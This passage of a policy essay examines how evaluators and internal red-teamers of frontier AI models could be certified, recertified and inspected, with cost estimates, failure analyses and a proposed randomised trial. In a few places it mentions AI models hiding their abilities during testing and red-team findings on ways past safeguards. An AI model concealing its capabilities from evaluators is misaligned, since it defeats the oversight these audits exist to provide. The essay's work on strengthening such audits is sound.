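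BCS says a professional register is the likely way to show who follows the code of ethics. Renewal could require a practical test, or only a fee and a promise. The consortium's founding members include Britain's accreditation and standards bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Groves works, but none specialises in testing frontier models. Its framework will also have to suit roughly 12,500 people in British AI assurance, most of whom probably never test such a model. Frontier evaluators might therefore need a separate specialty with its own renewal rules.

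| Proposal | Who would hold the credential | Who would oversee it | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Individuals and firms | Non-profit body with government approval of its standards | No interval; the body could revoke credentials |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI auditors | Federal clearinghouse | No date in the headline recommendations |
| British consortium | Individuals, perhaps through a register | Undecided | Undecided |
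| U.S. House of Representatives bill, July text | Mainly firms | Commerce Department | No fixed term; revocation if methods become obsolete |

### Which duty would catch a missed danger?

An outside team might audit a new model and report that the model can't break into a well-defended company network by itself. Two months after release, criminals might use it to do that. Testing the evaluators, accrediting their firm or inspecting the audit might have prevented this, depending on why the team missed the ability.

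Suppose first that the team lacked skill, so it gave the model poor tools and too little time, then mistook a low score for inability. A planted-fault test might have exposed this weakness beforehand if it included a model that needs better tools to show what it can do, but a multiple-choice exam probably wouldn't have. Accreditation could have helped if it required the firm to review its evaluators' work. An inspector who repeated the audit would have had a good chance of finding the ability, but only if this audit was among those selected for repetition. If inspectors repeat one audit in ten and, in three out of four cases, find what the first team missed, they catch 7.5% of misses. To prevent harm, they must also finish before the model is released.

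Now suppose the team was excellent but had only three days with the public version of the model, whose safeguards blocked the attack. Testing the evaluators again would not have helped. An accrediting body could have forbidden the firm to give a clean report without a minimum level of access. An inspector reading the file could have seen that the conclusion was stronger than the team's access justified. But repeating the audit with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would probably have repeated the mistake, so inspectors would need the power to demand more access than the original team had.

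Finally, suppose the team found the ability, but its firm softened the report to keep the client. Everyone involved could still have passed every skills test. Rules on ownership and payment would have reduced the temptation, and a clearinghouse would have taken the choice of auditor away from the client. An inspector could have compared the test logs with the report if the firm had kept them.

| Why the team missed or hid the danger | Test of the evaluators | Accreditation of the firm | Inspection of the audit |
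|---|---|---|---|
| Weak skill | Good chance, if the test covers the weakness | Some chance, if the firm must review its staff's work | Good chance, if inspectors repeat this audit |
| Poor access | None | Good chance, if the rules set minimum access | Good chance, if inspectors get fuller access |
| Conflict of interest | None | Some chance, through limits on ownership and payment | Good chance, if the logs survive |

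Auditors in other fields commonly face problems with access and conflicts of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes clear precedents for both, including auditors compromised by the companies that choose or pay them. It also gives the example of firms that check companies' environmental and social reports using standards so general that readers get little practical assurance. Retesting those firms' auditors wouldn't help much, because there would be no clear standard to test them against.

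Inspection could catch all three kinds of failure, but it covers only a sample and usually comes late. A personal test would check every evaluator before the work starts, but it would detect only weak skill. Nobody has measured how often each cause leads to a bad AI audit. If most failures come from poor access, money spent on recertification would do more good elsewhere.

Governments will probably find firms easier to regulate than people, because there are fewer of them and a firm can pay a fine. But, as with the Illinois law, a qualified firm can still send beginners. To address this, accreditation could require the firm to appoint a team leader with a current certificate and someone qualified in each danger under test, and to remain responsible for the whole audit. The House bill would similarly require subcontractors to meet the same staff qualification requirements as the main auditor.

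### Should the rules cover developers' own red-teamers?

A scheme limited to outside auditors would leave out the developer's own testers, who test each model first and know it best. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so these testers' results matter before the public has access. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require outside auditors to examine the catastrophic risks of that internal use, but it wouldn't require the developer's own testers to hold a licence. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the U.S. government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), includes "critical personnel inside AI companies" among the people on whom good evaluation depends. The European code of practice already describes suitable backgrounds for such staff.

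The usual objection to examining these staff is secrecy, which is a bigger problem for some tests than others. An examiner can give candidates a flawed model built for the test and never see the developer's own. Reviewing a red-teamer's recent work is much harder, because it may describe unreleased models or ways past safeguards that criminals would want, and the examiner might work for a rival. An inspector could read such files on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, but that would be too slow and expensive to do for everyone on a large red team.

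The employer's control over its staff is a more serious problem. A developer decides how much time people get to prepare for a test, and can move someone who fails to a job with a different title but much the same duties. It can also ignore a warning from its best evaluator. A credential might help that evaluator a little, since public proof of skill makes it easier to find another job, and a professional code gives them a reason to refuse to sign a misleading report. But it doesn't give them a say in whether the company releases the model. As CDT points out, outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in other perspectives, so certified internal teams would still need outside checks.

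Outside examiners would also have to decide which tools to allow, since a developer's staff may rely on private tools that automate much of an evaluation. Letting an internal team use its own tools in the test seems acceptable, because the team will use the same tools on the real model. The certificate should then lapse when the holder changes employer, or at least be suspended until they pass again with the new employer's tools.

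Testing only the people who lead evaluations or sign the conclusions behind a release would be enough at first. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord had two such people for each of four kinds of danger, the scheme would cover 48 people. A junior engineer who runs scripts could work under them without a certificate. Companies would find it harder to avoid the rule by changing job titles, because it would apply to whoever signed.

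Developers could also test whole teams without warning. A senior manager could add a model with a planted flaw to the normal queue and see whether the red team reports it. The team would behave as it usually does, which an announced exam can't guarantee, and no secrets would leave the company. An outside examiner would have to supply the flawed model and watch the manager, who might otherwise tip off the team. The manager would also have to disclose the test before anyone based a real release decision on it.

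### How often, and on what?

Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, so that people can show the expertise they use. Combined with the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, this suggests testing the common core once and the specialties repeatedly. The core would cover slow-changing subjects such as statistics, test design, evidence handling and professional ethics. A chemist who found the core a waste of time could still work in a limited role under a certified leader.

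Supervised written questions would be enough to test the core. Planted faults would test the specialties better because they show whether someone notices a problem without being pointed to it. Red-teamers also need a way to get credit for attacks that no examiner has thought of. The scheme could count finding and documenting a serious new weakness in a current model as a renewal, since it demonstrates the skill being tested.

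Testing evaluators in the specialties twice a year seems reasonable, with about ten small cases each time. British mammogram readers already follow a similar timetable. If half of the material goes out of date in 1.5 years, as in the earlier illustration, and evaluators catch up fully for each session, an average of 89% of what they learned would still be valid between sessions, compared with 80% for an annual test. Ten cases are too few to judge someone fairly, but each person would complete 50 in two and a half years. A certificate could be based on the latest 50 results, with early feedback on each batch.

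This need not cost more than a large annual exam. Four specialties with 20 new cases a year each would need 80 cases. At the earlier guess of 100 hours a case and $200 an hour, writing them would cost $1.6 million, compared with $4 million for four annual exams with 50 new cases each. Both sessions would need supervision, given the cheating at accounting firms.

Some events should bring the next check forward. An evaluator who returns after six months away could do a batch of cases and work under supervision on a current model before leading an audit. When researchers discover a new way for models to hide their abilities, examiners could send everyone in that specialty a short exercise within weeks. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to revisit their audits after a major release or a serious incident. Examiners would find it difficult to decide which discoveries matter enough,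 and evaluators would soon resent a compulsory exercise for every new paper.

### What should happen to people who fail?

An automatic ban after one bad result would be a mistake in such a small field. Suppose that 270 of 300 evaluators can find 95% of faults, and that the pass mark is 45 out of 50 cases. About ten of the 270 would fail through bad luck. If the scheme removed only people who also failed a second set of 50 new cases, fewer than one of the 270, on average, would lose a certificate through bad luck. Someone who finds only 80% of faults would still fail both sets about 90% of the time.

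A first failure could lead to private feedback, some training and a colleague's review of current work. After a second, the person would lose the endorsement in that specialty but could still contribute to audits in a limited role. The firm should also check the person's recent audits of models still in use, because recertification might otherwise protect future clients but leave earlier mistakes in place. American laboratories already recheck the slides of smear readers who fail twice.

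If a second attempt is allowed, a weak evaluator may go on working for several months before losing the endorsement, and could approve a dangerous model during that time. The review of the evaluator's current work therefore has to begin after the first failure, even if the examiners are not yet sure that the evaluator is weak.

### Should existing evaluators be exempt?

Exempting people already in the field, as the medical boards did for doctors with lifetime certificates, would defeat much of the purpose of recertification. If the field has 300 people today, grows by a quarter each year and loses nobody, the exempt group would still make up 51% of it after three years. That group would also include most of the senior people who lead audits.

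Experienced evaluators can fairly complain that they would be risking their careers on the first version of an exam, which will contain bad questions. The scheme could make everyone sit the specialty tests from the start but attach no consequences to the results for two years. Examiners would learn which cases are too easy or wrong. Meanwhile, clients would have to rely on experience and references, as they do now.

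The people who write the test cases would need a separate arrangement. If each specialty had two teams of writers, each team could take the other's cases. That may be difficult in biology, where very few specialists understand frontier models, and the scheme might have to accept a review of the writers' work instead of a test.

### Who should run the tests?

The experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who is best placed to certify AI assurance professionals. Each of the obvious candidates has a drawback:

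- Developers have the newest models and many of the best specialists, but they would be examining the people who check their products.
- A professional body such as BCS knows how to run exams and registers, but would have to hire frontier expertise and may depend on fees.
- Government institutes have tested frontier models and can keep secrets, but a change of government could change their standards.

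Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo from an American think tank, warns that politicised decisions about models could let more dangerous ones reach the market. A government that can influence those decisions could also influence who counts as qualified to evaluate the models. The most attractive option to run the tests is therefore the independent non-profit body suggested by Brundage and colleagues. They want it to have several funding sources and a board with a substantial share of members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It could hire government specialists to write the most sensitive test cases, such as those on biological weapons.

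Developers would still have to lend the examiner recent models, or candidates would practise on models a generation behind. A law or contract could make such lending a condition of accepting the certificate. A developer might object that planting a flaw in a model requires deeper access than it gives its own auditors. In that case, examiners could train flaws into open models and use the developer's newest model only for exercises that need ordinary access.

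### One certificate or several national ones?

Separate national tests would be expensive given how few evaluators there are. If America, Britain and the European Union each ran a scheme for the same 300 evaluators at the $4.8 million a year estimated earlier, and everyone needed all three certificates, the total would be about $14 million a year. The extra tests would mostly measure the same skills, since evaluators face the same problems in each place, such as detecting abilities that a model hides during testing.

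Countries could share the practical test and each add a short written exam on local law. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to be able to appoint and remove members of the oversight body's board, so that no single government controls it. The British consortium plans to recommend how its skills framework should fit with international ones. Each country would still decide its own security clearances, so some evaluators would be unable to work on classified tests abroad, whatever their score.

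If countries instead kept their own tests and recognised each other's certificates, candidates would have a reason to choose the easiest test. That would create the same race between countries that Faveri and colleagues expect between private certifiers. Including the same few secret cases in every test would help expose low standards. If one country's candidates did as well on those cases as candidates elsewhere but passed far more often overall, its pass mark would be too low. China would be much harder to include, because the Chinese and American governments would both be wary of sharing cases that reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities.

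### A trial of recertification

Examiners couldn't test the whole field at once, so a new scheme would have to start gradually. If a lottery decided who went first, researchers could compare those evaluators with the ones still waiting. This would avoid a weakness of much of the research on recertifying doctors, in which those who kept their certificates may have been more conscientious to begin with.

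Everyone would examine ten small cases with hidden faults before a lottery decided who joined the scheme. A year later, they would examine ten new cases, of kinds that neither the renewal test nor its preparation material had covered. Otherwise, people in the scheme might do better only because they had practised for that sort of exam. The markers wouldn't know who was in the scheme.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none, the number of cases per group is roughly

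*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the share of faults that people find without the scheme and *p*₂ the share they find with it. If the scheme raises the share from 60% to 75%, *n* is 149. One person's ten results tend to be alike, however, so they contain less information than ten results from different people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many cases. That is 283, or 29 people in each group.

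| Share of faults found without and with the scheme | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 29 | 58 |
| 60% and 70% | 68 | 136 |
| 60% and 65% | 279 | 558 |

A gain of five percentage points might well be worth having, but a field of 300 people is too small to detect it this way in a single year. Assigning whole teams to each group would require even more people, but it may be necessary because colleagues who sit together will share what they learn.

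The medical evidence doesn't separate the effect of studying from the effect of having to pass a test, so a third group of 29 could receive the reading list and practice cases without having to pass anything. If this group improved as much as the one that faced the test, employers could get the benefit without a certification scheme.

Researchers should also repeat a sample of real audits. A second team would start with the same access as the first and then receive more, without knowing what the first team had concluded or whether the first team's members were in the scheme. If the second team found an unreported danger with the original access, the first team probably lacked skill or effort. If it found the danger only with more access, the original access was probably too limited. If the first team's logs already contained clear evidence of the danger, a specialist could investigate whether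 the team had overlooked it or the firm had left it out of the report.

These repeat audits would show which kind of failure is most common, but they couldn't replace the planted faults as a measure of the scheme's effect, because 20 audits would include only about two models with a dangerous ability if one model in ten has one. Repeating 20 audits would cost $6.4 million in staff time at the earlier guess of $320,000 each, not counting the extra work with fuller access. Developers would also have to let a second team in, and some would refuse, perhaps those with the most to hide.

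The result would favour recertification if the tested group found clearly more of the unfamiliar faults than both other groups, without raising more false alarms. Fewer skill-related misses in the repeated audits would add some support. The result would count against recertification if people improved only on faults like those in the exam, or if the group with the reading list did just as well. With 29 people per group, a finding of no difference would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so a large benefit would be unlikely but a smaller one would still be quite possible.

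Researchers would have to keep counting people who left the field, or the scheme could appear to improve skill merely by driving some evaluators out. Results on the cases from before the lottery would show how skilled those people were. Losing mostly weak evaluators could be a benefit, but losing the best scorers or the only specialist in a particular danger could make audits worse, even if the average score of those who stayed went up.
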